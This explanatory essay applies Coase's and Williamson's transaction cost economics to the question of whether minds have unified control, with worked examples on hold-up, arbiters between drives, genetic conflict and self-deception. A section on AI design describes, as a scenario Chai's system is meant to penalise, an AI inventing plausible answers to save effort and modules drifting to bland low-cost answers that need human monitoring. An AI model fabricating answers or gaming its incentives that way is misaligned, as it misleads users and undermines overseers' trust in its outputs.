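# Markets versus hierarchy in Coase and Williamson as a model of unified control in minds

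## Why do firms exist, according to Coase and Williamson?

Transaction cost economics explains why people coordinate some work by buying and selling and other work by giving orders inside a firm. Its premise is that exchange has costs. The parties have to find each other, bargain, write terms, check that each side performs, and enforce the agreement if one does not. Economists call the total cost of these activities the transaction cost. The British economist Ronald Coase applied the idea to the study of firms in 1937. From the early 1970s, the American economist Oliver Williamson developed it into a theory that makes predictions.

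The theory compares two basic ways of getting people to act together. In a market, people coordinate through voluntary exchange, and each party keeps its own gains and may refuse a deal. In a hierarchy, someone with authority decides, and the others follow without striking a new bargain each time. A restaurant uses a market when it buys bread from a bakery and a hierarchy when it tells its own baker to have forty rolls ready by noon.

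The comparison may be useful outside economics. Philosophers and psychologists often picture a mind as a collection of drives or specialised parts that compete over what the agent does next. If giving orders costs people less than bargaining under certain conditions, perhaps similar conditions push the parts of a mind towards a single authority, and without those conditions the mind remains a coalition. Coase and Williamson were writing about firms and did not apply their argument to minds, so we first need to understand the economics on its own terms.

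### Coase's marginal rule

Economists in the 1930s held that prices coordinate an economy. If some kind of labour earns more in one trade than in another, workers move until the difference disappears, and nobody needs to plan it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this description fails inside a firm. A workman who moves from one department to another goes because his employer orders him to, regardless of relative prices. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate the economy.

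Coase rejected several explanations for why firms exist. One was that some people enjoy working under direction. Such people would accept lower pay to do so, and Coase thought most people preferred the opposite. A more popular explanation was that the division of labour needs an integrating force to prevent chaos. Coase replied that prices already integrate an economy of specialists, so specialisation alone cannot explain the firm. Similarly, nobody can infer that a mind has a controller just because it has many specialised parts.

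Coase argued that firms exist because using prices has a cost. A buyer must discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this bargaining, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer knows about what he will want. The contract can therefore fix only the general kind of service and let the buyer decide the details later. When the buyer directs the work in this way, Coase called the relationship a firm.

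Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which Coase thought rises as the firm grows because a manager with more to organise makes more mistakes and uses resources less well. He did not fully explain this rise, since a manager could in principle leave well-run units alone and step in only where it helps. His marginal rule, which follows from comparing this cost with that of using the market, is that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

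Suppose that buying any one service on the market has a transaction cost of 6. Organising the first such service inside the firm costs 2, the second 3, the third 4, and so on. The firm gains by organising the first four services itself, breaks even on the fifth and buys the sixth on the market. The same rule can produce large or small firms. Coase noted that an invention such as the telephone lowers the costs of both managing and trading at a distance, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls further.

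### Employment as accepted authority

According to Coase, a worker in a firm makes one contract instead of many. In return for pay, he "agrees to obey the directions of an entrepreneur within certain limits". The limits matter as much as the obedience, and Coase remarked that a contract without them would amount to voluntary slavery.

Herbert Simon, who later taught Williamson, gave the formal treatment in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which distinguishes a sales contract from an employment contract. In a sales contract, the parties fix both the task and the price at the outset. In an employment contract, they fix a wage and a range of tasks, and the employer picks a task from that range later, when he knows more. The worker grants the employer this authority in advance. He will grant it for little extra pay if he hardly minds which of the tasks he does, and the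 employer values it highly if he cannot yet tell which one he will need.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a buyer will need either filing or deliveries tomorrow, with even odds, and cannot tell which today. The right task is worth 10 to him and the wrong one 4. Filing costs the worker 3 in effort, and deliveries cost him 4. A sales contract for filing is worth 7 on average and costs the worker 3, for a joint gain of 4. An employment contract lets the buyer wait and order the right task. That is worth 10 and costs the worker 3.5 on average, for a joint gain of 6.5, which the wage divides between them. If the roads ice over, deliveries cost the worker 12. An employer who pays the same wage either way still orders deliveries half the time, and the joint gain drops to 2.5, less than under the sales contract. The parties do better to exclude deliveries on icy roads from the employer's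 authority. Simon's model gives conditions of this kind for when rational parties will choose employment and where they will set the limits of the employer's authority.

Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, report that Coase came to see his emphasis on employment as the main weakness of his 1937 article, because it misdirected attention. Williamson instead used as his model case a manufacturer's decision whether to make a component or buy it from a supplier.

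### Williamson's three conditions

Coase did not identify which transactions are expensive to carry out on a market, so anyone could explain any arrangement after the fact by supposing that the alternative would have cost more. Critics called his theory a tautology. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) conceded that the complaint had force and set out to identify the features of a transaction that make market exchange hazardous.

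Two of his conditions concern the parties. Bounded rationality means that decision-makers are limited in what they can know, foresee and compute. Opportunism means pursuing one's own interest by deceit or broken promises. Williamson assumed only that some people behave this way some of the time, and that others have trouble telling in advance who they are. The remaining condition, asset specificity, is the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. A die that stamps the door of a single car model is highly specific, while a delivery van is hardly specific at all.

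Williamson then removed the conditions one at a time and asked what would be enough to make the exchange work.

| Bounded rationality | Opportunism | Asset specificity | What the parties can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | present | present | planning |
| present | absent | present | promise |
| present | present | absent | competition |
| present | present | present | none of these; they need governance |

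If the parties could foresee everything, even dishonest ones could write a contract that covers every eventuality. With ordinary foresight, they write an incomplete contract, one that leaves open what happens in some circumstances. This does no harm between people who keep their word, because each can promise to share information and act for their joint benefit whenever a gap appears. Some economists think firms would still have a purpose among such people, but this is disputed. And if nobody has made a specific investment, a trader who suspects his partner can find another one.

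Uncertainty must also be present. Tadelis and Williamson stress that a specific asset poses no hazard in itself, because a long-term contract could in principle settle every future decision in advance. Problems arise when something happens that the contract did not cover, the stakes are high enough to tempt one side to stop cooperating, and courts are too slow or know too little about the business to fill the gap.

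In the last row, Williamson uses "governance" to mean more than hierarchy. It covers any arrangement the parties set up to deal with what the contract left open, including arbitration, deposits that a cheat would forfeit, and common ownership under one management. When all three conditions hold, planning, promise and competition are not enough, but the conditions do not by themselves establish that the parties need a boss.

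### How competition turns into dependence

Asset specificity reduces competition over time. If ten companies bid to build a pipeline to a refinery, the refinery starts with ten possible partners, and the bidders may have other refineries to serve. Once the winner has laid the pipe, the nine losers can compete only by building a second line, and the winner cannot move its line elsewhere without heavy loss. Williamson called this change from many bidders to two mutually dependent parties the fundamental transformation. It can also happen without heavy equipment, as when a supplier's staff learn the customer's routines and the two sides develop a shared shorthand. An outsider who bids when the contract comes up for renewal lacks both advantages.

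Dependence of this kind makes hold-up possible, where one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. Suppose the pipeline cost 100 and would be worth 20 in its next best use. Before construction, the builder would refuse any deal that returned less than 100 over running costs, but once the pipeline is built, he does better by accepting 25 than by walking away with 20. A refinery that is his only customer can therefore push the payment down towards 20, which puts 80 of the original 100 at risk. An oil tanker may also have cost 100, but its owner can take it to another customer. If another company would charter it on terms worth 98, only 2 is at risk.

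The contrast between pipelines and tankers comes from Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, though their version reverses who is at risk. The oil wells and refineries along the line are "hostage" to the pipeline's owner, who can pay producers little more than the cost of lifting the oil and charge refiners up to the price of their next best supply. They therefore expected producers and refiners to own pipelines jointly, but to see no need to do so with tankers.

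They also measured the exposure. A press owner leases his machine to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would earn the equivalent of $1,000 if moved elsewhere, so $3,000 a day depends on its staying where it is. But a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, so the first cannot push the price below that without losing the press, and only $2,000 a day is open to hold-up. A rival customer therefore matters as much as the cost of moving the machine. The pipeline owner's exposure of 80 would likewise shrink if there were a second refinery at the end of the line.

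Klein and colleagues argued that hold-up wastes resources as well as shifting money between the parties, because people who expect it protect themselves. The publisher pays for standby presses he would not otherwise want, firms hold larger stocks, and investors choose general-purpose equipment that does the job less well. Common ownership removes the motive for hold-up, since an owner gains nothing by holding himself up.

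Ownership is one remedy among several. A customer can also pay a supplier slightly more than the going rate for as long as the supplier behaves. The supplier will then stay honest if the expected future premiums are worth more than what it would gain by cheating once. This scheme is known to fail when both sides know which deal will be the last, because the supplier gains by cheating in that one, which undermines trust in the deal before it, and so on back to the start. Sometimes ownership is not available. In another of their examples, a peach grower has spent $300,000 growing fruit that is now ripe and worth $400,000. Pickers who can keep other labour out may refuse to harvest it for less than $390,000, when the ordinary wage bill would be $45,000. The grower cannot own the pickers, so he has to rely on family labour, a forfeitable bond or the union's concern for its reputation.

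Specificity can also disappear, as in Williamson's example of a remote mining town before the age of the car. A miner who builds his own house there puts his savings into an asset that has value only while the mine employs him, so he will demand higher wages to cover the risk. It is cheaper for the company to own the houses and rent them on terms that let miners leave easily. Mobile homes later removed much of the problem by making housing less specific to the mine, without any change in how trustworthy miners or mine owners were.

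### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

Williamson thought the main job of any form of organisation was to adapt when circumstances change, and he distinguished two kinds of adaptation. In *The Economics of Governance*, Williamson (2005) took the first from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who admired how traders who each know very little adjust separately to a price change. He took the second from the management writer Chester Barnard, who was interested in changes that several parts of an organisation must make together and on purpose. Markets handle separate adjustment well, but when two parties who depend on each other have to change course together in a market, they must bargain again, and each has reason to haggle over the gain or keep quiet about it.

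Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, described markets and hierarchies as having opposite strengths. In a market, incentives are strong because each party keeps what it earns, but neither can command the other, and courts enforce the terms of their contracts. In a hierarchy, incentives are weaker but command is strong. Courts will hear a dispute between two firms about a late delivery, but not the same dispute between two divisions of one firm, which the firm must settle itself.

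A hybrid lies between a market and a hierarchy. It is a long-term contract between independent parties with extra safeguards. Williamson's example in the 2005 lecture is a 32-year agreement to supply coal to the Nevada Power Company. If circumstances made the terms unfair to one side, that side had to produce evidence, and both had to seek a remedy in good faith. If they didn't agree within sixty days, the matter went to arbitration. Each company kept its own profits and management, but both had agreed in advance to let an outsider settle certain conflicts.

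Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, put the three forms on one diagram. Let *k* stand for asset specificity, and let *M*(*k*), *X*(*k*) and *H*(*k*) be the costs of governing a transaction by market, hybrid and hierarchy. With no specificity the market is cheapest and hierarchy dearest:

*M*(0) < *X*(0) < *H*(0)

All three costs rise with specificity, but the market's rises fastest and the hierarchy's slowest:

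*M*′ > *X*′ > *H*′ > 0

The intercepts reflect a hierarchy's administrative costs and weaker incentives, which are present even when there are no specialized investments to protect. The slopes reflect the growing need for joint adaptation, which a market can achieve only through repeated, risky renegotiation.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the market costs 10 + 4*k*, the hybrid 20 + 2*k* and the hierarchy 30 + *k*, where *k* is the level of specificity. The market is cheapest until *k* reaches 5, the hybrid between 5 and 10, and the hierarchy beyond 10. At *k* = 8, the three cost 42, 36 and 38. If the hybrid's starting cost rises from 20 to 25, it is never the cheapest, although the order of intercepts and slopes is the same. The choice then jumps from market to hierarchy when *k* is about 6.7. Williamson's inequalities don't determine how wide the range where the hybrid is cheapest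 is, or whether there is one. That depends on how cheaply independent parties can set up safeguards such as arbitration.

### How well the prediction has held up

The central prediction is that firms are more likely to bring a transaction in-house when the assets behind it are more specific to that transaction. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and cited reviewers who found them broadly corroborative. He was reporting on his own theory, but the volume of work is impressive for a claim that critics had once dismissed as untestable. Simple comparisons between trades also support the prediction. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers, who cannot wait a day for another printer, generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can send work almost anywhere, generally do not. Natural gas pipelines fitted less well, since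 their owners were often independent of the gas producers. Klein and colleagues suggested that federal price regulation was already protecting the parties. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once an exception is known.

Specificity and common ownership may also be correlated partly because ownership leads to specificity. Firms choose how specialised to make their equipment, as both Klein and colleagues and Williamson acknowledged, and a company that already owns two stages of production can safely fit them closely together. The evidence for the correlation is stronger than the evidence that hold-up causes it.

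The best-known example offered of hold-up is General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. In Klein and colleagues' account, the two signed a ten-year contract in 1919, when the industry was moving to closed metal bodies that required specialised stamping machines. To protect Fisher's investment, General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. This left General Motors exposed to overcharging, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, with interest on capital excluded from cost. Demand then grew far more than expected. General Motors came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926.

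Coase and several other economists rejected this reading. They denied that Fisher had exploited General Motors and challenged the account of where Fisher built its plants. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, revisited the case and presented the hold-up argument as an extension of Coase's own theory, and he was still defending it against Coase and others in 2000. The argument also faces a difficulty visible in the original article, because General Motors had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher in 1919. Klein and colleagues replied that the Fisher brothers had kept full control despite the sale. If so, owning most of a supplier does not protect a buyer who cannot give it orders. Otherwise, General Motors could already direct Fisher's work in 1919, and the 1926 merger did not move the making of car bodies from a market into a hierarchy.

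## What would count as a market, a contract or a manager inside a mind?

Economists still disagree about whether General Motors controlled Fisher Body before 1926, even though they have contracts and share records. A mind leaves no such records, so we need to say what a market or a hierarchy would look like in one before asking which its parts form. The mental counterparts below are mostly inferences, though economists who model the brain have used some of them.

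### Translating the terms

Williamson took the transaction as his basic unit of analysis. The closest equivalent in a mind is the transfer of a scarce resource between parts. The resource might be attention, computing time, space in working memory or control of the muscles.

| In the economy | In a mind | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Transfer of a scarce resource between parts | No money changes hands |
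| Transaction cost | Time, energy and errors spent settling who gets the resource | Much of it arises without any haggling |
| Specific asset | A skill or representation useful to only one other part | Learning may make it more general |
| Contract | A standing rule or habit that settles a recurring conflict in advance | No court enforces it |
| Authority | A gate whose decision takes effect whether or not the parts agree | The gate may have no aims of its own |
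| Market | Transfers that either part can block, with each keeping its own gains | Parts can seldom leave for another partner |

Bounded rationality is the easiest of Williamson's three conditions to apply to a brain, because no part of a brain has all the information the others have. In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, Brocas and Carrillo (2008) modelled a brain in which one system lacks information that another has. The uninformed system therefore imposes a rule that ties higher consumption to more work.

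The things a brain learns differ in their asset specificity. Suppose one brain region learns to decode the pattern in which another represents the position of the hand. If the second region stops sending that pattern, most of what the first has learned becomes useless. Walking is a more general skill, since an animal can use it whether it is hungry, thirsty or afraid.

Transaction costs are easiest to observe in groups of AI agents, because the agents pass work to one another in text. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding up six quantities: tokens and delay, handoffs between agents, information lost in compression, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. Most of these costs would remain even if every agent were honest and had the same goal. But a manager's orders also pass between agents and can lose meaning on the way. Williamson warned that a large transaction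 cost helps explain why people choose a hierarchy over a market only if the cost differs between the two. Likewise, slow or noisy communication between the parts of a mind favours an arbiter only if the arbiter reduces the amount of communication needed.

Competition alone does not make a market, because the parties must also be able to refuse a trade. Software can meet this standard. In their 1988 paper *Markets and Computation*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed systems in which memory and processor time have owners, who charge other pieces of software for using them. Resources change hands only by mutual consent. When brain regions compete for attention, the losing region does not trade anything away, so the contest alone is not a market.

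A mind is hard to compare with an economy partly because it has no court. Firms rarely sue each other, but Williamson argued that being able to sue limits what either side can threaten. Miller and Drexler noted that software can substitute for a court by making violations impossible, whereas human law can only punish them.

Parts of a mind also have few alternative partners. Hunger cannot move to a different body, so it may depend on the other drives even when all the skills involved are general.

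Finally, all the parts share one body's fate. If the animal starves, its thirst drive dies too. This resembles common ownership, which removes the motive for hold-up, but the parts may still conflict. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, found that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. Whether conflicting parts also have interests that they would cheat to serve is a separate question.

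The parts of a mind have no outside court, have little chance of leaving and share the same fate, so a mind resembles a single firm even before we compare costs. This does not show that minds are hierarchies, because a firm can let its departments settle conflicts among themselves instead of sending them to head office. A fairer comparison is between these two kinds of firm.

### Three meanings of unified control

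"Unified control" can mean that one mechanism selects the agent's actions, that one set of preferences governs what it selects, or that the parts no longer have goals of their own. The first can be true of a mind when the other two are false, but people who argue about whether minds are unified can easily confuse the three.

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) describes a selector that settles every conflict but doesn't consistently serve any goal. Many processors submit items of information to a tree of local contests. At each branch, a small circuit compares two items and passes one upwards, until a single item reaches the top. In one example, four items have weights of 3, 3, 1 and 4, and an item with weight 3 wins. In this version of the contest, the winner can depend on where the processors sit in the tree.

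One set of preferences can also govern parts that keep their own goals. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, modelled a central executive that divides a fixed supply of resources among three brain systems. The executive maximises the sum of their performances, while each system maximises only its own. The executive cannot observe the needs of two of the systems, and it cannot pay them to report those needs honestly. If it gave more to whichever system asked for more, both would benefit from exaggerating their needs.

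The best rule guarantees each of these two systems a minimum and makes any extra depend on the other's needs. If each is guaranteed 4 units and one needs only 2, the other's cap rises by less than 2, because the third system also takes a share. Alonso and colleagues showed that the executive can reach the same result without asking for reports. Each system uses resources until it has enough, and the executive decides whether to release more. An observer might mistake this for uncoordinated competition, even though a single objective governs it.

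An agent can behave consistently even if its parts still have different goals. In Bisin and Iantchev's model (*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, 2010), two modules each recommend an action, and a third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference point. If the reference point is 6 and the recommendations are 5 and 9, the agent does 5. The module that recommended 9 still recommends 9 next time. In a stable environment, the model predicts that the modules disagree in this way within a large part of the population, even though almost all agents behave alike.

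Goals can also merge without a central selector. In economics, team theory studies organisations whose members want the same thing but cannot share everything they know. For example, two rescuers searching opposite sides of a mountain have the same goal, but each must decide alone where to look next.

Even if the theory of the firm applied perfectly to minds, it would support only some of these claims. An employee who obeys an order may still want shorter hours, and a hierarchy lets his employer set his hours without changing what he wants. The theory could therefore give us reason to expect an arbiter in a mind, and perhaps one set of preferences behind its decisions, but no reason to expect the mind's parts to lose their own goals.

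### Two drives and one body

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes survival as meeting several conflicting demands with a single body. Suppose an animal's hunger and thirst conflict repeatedly over a season about where it should walk. The drives could settle each conflict by bargaining, with their signals pushing against each other until one gives way, perhaps in return for going first next time. Alternatively, an arbiter could decide where the animal walks.

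Let *k* be the specificity of the skills that the two drives have developed around each other. In invented units of time and energy, the season's costs are:

bargaining: *N*(1 + 2*k*)

arbiter: 60 + 2*N*

Bargaining needs no set-up, but each settlement takes longer when the drives depend more on each other. Building the arbiter takes 60 units. Each decision then takes another 2, because the arbiter has to collect information that the drives already have and will sometimes choose badly.

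At *k* = 0, bargaining costs 1 per conflict and the arbiter costs 2, so bargaining is always cheaper. At *k* = 1, bargaining costs 3 per conflict, and the arbiter is cheaper once there are more than 60 conflicts. At *k* = 3, bargaining costs 7 per conflict, and the arbiter is cheaper above 12 conflicts. In general, when *k* is above one half, the arbiter is cheaper if the number of conflicts, *N*, is greater than 60/(2*k* − 1). When *k* is one half or less, no number of conflicts justifies building the arbiter.

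These results assume that the arbiter's costs stay the same as specificity rises, whereas in Williamson's diagram the costs of hierarchy also rise, though more slowly than those of the market. If each decision cost 2 + *k*, the arbiter would never be worth building at *k* = 1, and at *k* = 3 it would be worth building only for more than 30 conflicts. The set-up cost matters just as much. If the animal already has an arbiter for other purposes and can use it here with no set-up cost, the arbiter is the better option at *k* = 1 from the first conflict. An arbiter might therefore persist in a mind where it would not be worth building from scratch.

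Having many drives is not enough to show that a mind needs an arbiter. Ten drives form 45 pairs, and each pair may need its own way of settling conflicts. With an arbiter, each drive needs only one connection, but a shared protocol could achieve the same saving. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that when AI agents in business use a common protocol, the cost of connecting *n* of them grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². In a brain, a common scale of signal strength might play this role, allowing conflicts between drives to be settled without an arbiter.

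### Predictions about frequency, specificity and uncertainty

Researchers who apply Williamson's theory usually look at three features of a transaction, which *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) lists as asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency. Each suggests a prediction about minds, as long as something eliminates inefficient arrangements. Firms that organise their work badly lose money, but in a mind the pressure would have to come from natural selection, learning or a designer.

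Frequent conflicts should come under an arbiter more often than rare ones, because they spread the effort of setting one up over more decisions. In the example, however, this holds only when *k* is above one half. Repetition can also make bargaining easier, since a part that gives way now can get something in return later. The theory therefore predicts that frequency matters more when specificity is high. It would be in doubt if parts that depended heavily on each other and conflicted constantly kept settling their conflicts themselves, as quickly and accurately as an arbiter could.

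Researchers could test the effect of specificity in artificial systems by training some modules with many interchangeable partners and others with only one, while keeping the number of conflicts the same. The theory predicts that a gate able to override both sides will develop more often between exclusive partners. However, specificity may be no more fixed in modules than it is in firms. Modules might learn a common format that many others can read, which would remove the need for such a gate.

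Uncertainty matters because a standing rule, such as thirst always going first at dawn, can settle only the conflicts it covers. Let *p* be the share of conflicts that no such rule covers, and suppose specificity makes only those harder to settle, so that bargaining costs *N*(1 + 2*kp*). At *k* = 3, the arbiter costs less than bargaining above 12 conflicts if *p* is 1, and above 30 if *p* is one half. If *p* is one sixth or less, it never costs less. We should therefore expect habits to handle familiar conflicts and an arbiter to handle new ones. Many other theories of control predict this too, so it is weak evidence for this one. A more distinctive prediction is that new conflicts will need an arbiter less often when the parts involved have other partners.

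All these tests need a measure of specificity that does not depend on whether an arbiter is found. Otherwise, the complaint that Coase's theory was a tautology would apply here too, and with more force, since attention has no market price. Researchers also need to show that changing a supposed arbiter's output, while leaving the drives' signals alone, changes the action.

### Coase inside an AI system

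Miller and Drexler had already applied Coase's argument to software in *Markets and Computation*. They reasoned that keeping accounts for very small tasks uses more resources than it saves. For medium-sized tasks, accounts can help a central planner, but negotiation takes too many resources. Only large tasks justify the overhead of a market. They expected computing systems to become "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

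*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the argument to the parts of a single AI system. Chai believes that competition between modules reveals costs that a central controller could not calculate in advance, but that the overhead of making every parameter compete with every other would far outweigh the useful work. Following Coase's marginal rule, Chai places a module's boundary where coordinating a little more inside it would add as much overhead as competing across the boundary.

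The proposed system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. Chai wants this competition to penalise modules that cause bad behaviour. For example, if the system invents a plausible answer to save effort, the knowledge module detects a clash with its stored facts, and the modules that produced the answer lose resources in later rounds. Over time, modules should lose less by answering honestly than by inventing an answer.

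Chai's use of Coase gives a good reason to doubt both extremes, a system with no internal divisions and a market among single neurons, but it doesn't show where between them the boundaries should go. Chai measures no costs, and the designer fixes the five modules in advance. They correspond to the five elements of the Chinese *wuxing* scheme, and nothing in the argument rules out a sixth. Chai also leaves out asset specificity and hold-up, and so cannot say which modules should share an authority and which should deal with each other independently. Chai reports no experiment on the invented-answer example, but does acknowledge that the modules might all settle on bland, low-cost answers and that people would have to keep monitoring the system.

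*Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (Chai, 2026) makes a mathematical case for competition. It compares three ways of dividing resources among *N* modules over *T* rounds, which are equal shares, a gate that predicts the best division from the input, and a "competitive" rule that adjusts shares after seeing the results. Chai compares them by regret, which is how far a rule falls short of the best fixed division chosen in hindsight. Chai argues that in difficult cases regret grows like *T* for equal shares, *T*^(2/3) for the gate, and √(*T* log *N*) for the competitive rule. After a million rounds, ignoring constants and the logarithm, those rates give regrets of 1,000,000, 10,000 and 1,000 respectively. The paper only sketches the proofs, and Chai says that tests on realistic systems are still needed.

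This competition is not a market in the sense used here, because the modules make no bids and cannot refuse the shares they are given. A central rule multiplies each module's share by a factor that depends on its measured contribution, then rescales the shares to add up to one, much as a head office sets departmental budgets by results. If the bounds are right, they support using an arbiter that learns from results over one that relies on predictions, but they don't settle whether an arbiter is better than bargaining.

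Chai also mistakenly claims that in an unchanging environment, the modules' shares settle in proportion to their marginal contributions. If two modules do not affect each other and always contribute 0.8 and 0.4 per unit of resource, proportional shares would be two thirds and one third. But if both start with half and the rule's learning rate is 0.5, the better module has 55 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after ten, and eventually takes almost everything. *Alignment as Institutional Design* relies on proportional shares to make each module bear the losses it imposes on the others. Chai suggests that a designer could guarantee every module at least 5 per cent of the resources. That would stop one module from taking everything, but the designer would be setting part of the allocation by decree.

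## Can the parts of a mind be opportunistic?

Chai's plan to penalise misbehaving modules assumes that a module could gain by misbehaving. Williamson's argument depends on a similar assumption about firms, because promises are enough between parties who keep their word. If no part of a mind would ever cheat another, his argument gives no reason to expect an arbiter.

### What a part needs in order to cheat

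Suppose a supplier falsely tells a customer that his costs have risen. He gains if she pays more, but the two of them together gain nothing. He knows his costs and she does not, what he tells her affects what she pays, and he has some idea of what she will believe. Opportunism therefore requires up to four things of a party: its own payoff, private information, a way to use that information to influence others, and a model of those others.

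Only deceit in the full sense requires a model of the victim. Some orchids attract male wasps by resembling females, without knowing anything about wasps. The resemblance evolved because orchids that more closely resembled female wasps left more offspring. Something similar could happen in a mind if learning or evolution preserved parts that happened to exploit other parts.

A part of a mind can have a target without having a payoff of its own. It has its own payoff only if whatever makes it persist or gain influence can increase while the whole agent does worse. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* gives the example of the temperature sense, which typically has separate receptors for heat and cold. Their signals oppose each other, but it would be a mistake to suppose that one side wants the animal to freeze, since both kinds of receptor help the animal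 stay within the range it needs.

| Part | Payoff of its own | Private information | Influence through it | Model of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | no | yes | yes | no |
| Drive, such as hunger | doubtful | yes | yes | no |
| Interest selected by reward | yes | sometimes | yes | not required |
| Gene marked by parent of origin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Component trained on one shared loss | no | yes | yes | possible |

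A man who sets out for the shops on Saturday and finds himself driving to work has lost time because of a habit, but the habit doesn't benefit from his mistake. Spurrett describes habit and planning systems as a division of labour. Planning is slow and takes a lot of effort, so the animal has to reserve it for cases where it prevents enough mistakes to justify the time and effort. Hunger is a less clear case because it can make a person overeat. Yet the circuits that produce hunger do not multiply as a result, and natural selection shaped them to benefit the whole animal.

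The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses "interests" for competing patterns of behaviour that persist because they bring reward. These interests come closer to having payoffs of their own. An interest in smoking can persist because each cigarette brings relief within seconds, even if thirty years of smoking damages the smoker's lungs. The psychologist Robert Kurzban, in a discussion of his paper *Modularity and decision making*, similarly suggested that self-control involves some modules that serve immediate gains and others that serve gains spread over time.

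### Genes that gain at each other's expense

Genes are the clearest example of parts of one body with separate payoffs. Each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally ends up in half of its eggs or sperm. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, describe "segregation distorters", which interfere with cell division and end up in more than half of the eggs or sperm. They are one kind of selfish genetic element, a gene that spreads at the expense of others in the same body.

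Genes do not want anything, as the geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained in a review of a book on the subject. When biologists write that a gene "favours" an action, they mean that copies of the gene spread when its carriers act that way. Ågren and Patten defend this language as a way to generate hypotheses, as long as researchers then check those hypotheses with mathematical models of inheritance.

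The evolutionary biologist David Haig used it to explain genomic imprinting, in which chemical marks make a gene more or less active depending on which parent it came from. Spurrett recounts Haig's example of Bob, who has a half-sister, Maddy, through his mother. Suppose Bob can give Maddy a benefit of 3 but loses 1 himself by doing so. A gene from Bob's mother has an even chance of being in Maddy too, so for that gene helping is worth 1.5, more than the loss of 1. A gene from his father is not in Maddy at all, so helping brings it only the loss. An unmarked gene can respond only to the average chance of one in four, which makes helping worth 0.75, less than the loss, so it also favours refusing. The mark gives the gene the information it needs to act on its separate interest.

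Some genes do work against each other in this way. In mice, the gene *Igf2* is active when it comes from the father and makes a growth factor that promotes the growth of the fetus. Another gene, *Igf2r*, is active when it comes from the mother and makes a protein that breaks the growth factor down. When both are active, their effects largely cancel out, so the mouse uses energy on opposing processes that barely change its size. Publishers waste resources for a similar reason when they pay for standby presses because they fear hold-up.

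The step from genes to minds is much less secure. Trivers, who pioneered the study of parent-offspring conflict, has written that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". In a 2002 talk published by Edge as *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig suggested that painful indecision might be a political argument between agents within the mind, though he called this "very speculative". Haig's *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self* makes the more modest prediction that imprinted genes affect how people treat their relatives and may contribute to disorders of social behaviour.

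Spurrett grants that the genes conflict but denies that they produce conflicting agents in the brain. Suppose an infant's paternal genes favour more crying, because crying extracts more from the mother, and its maternal genes favour less. The baby ends up with a definite tendency to cry. That tendency may not be the best one for the genome as a whole, but the baby need not be inconsistent or torn. Genes can add, remove, strengthen or weaken a preference. Spurrett argues that none of these changes turns a single decision system into two agents, and that differences in gene activity are unlikely to build a new one.

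Genes could, however, exploit divisions that already exist. Researchers have studied mouse embryos made partly from cells with only paternal or only maternal genes. The paternal cells were relatively common in the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate basic drives, and the maternal cells in the cortex. If a larger hypothalamus gives drives more influence over behaviour, paternal and maternal genes might compete over its size. Spurrett calls such brain systems "proxies" for genetic interests, though the systems need not have interests of their own. Biologists including Trivers have found it mostly unclear what the mouse results mean.

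Even if the proxies are real, they give little support to a theory about bargaining. A gene that has enlarged the hypothalamus cannot reverse the change next week in return for a concession. Genes compete over generations and while the brain develops, so an arbiter that settles the brain's decisions from moment to moment would not replace that contest. The same genes might even compete over how the arbiter is built. An organism can still act coherently despite conflict among its genes. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, discuss the "paradox of the organism", that organisms appear to pursue unified purposes although selfish genes and cancer cells can erode them from within.

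### Who gains from self-deception?

Self-deception looks like direct evidence that one part of a mind can cheat another. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that it evolved to help people deceive others. A man who believes his own boast shows none of the signs of lying, avoids the mental effort of maintaining a lie, and may face milder punishment if others find him out. They say one person can be both deceiver and deceived because some mental processes are separate from others, so a conscious memory, for example, can differ from an unconscious one.

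Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, accepts that being wrong can be useful in dealing with other people but doubts that there is a single self to deceive. On a modular view, one system can hold a false belief while another holds a true one, so we need no further explanation of how a person fools himself.

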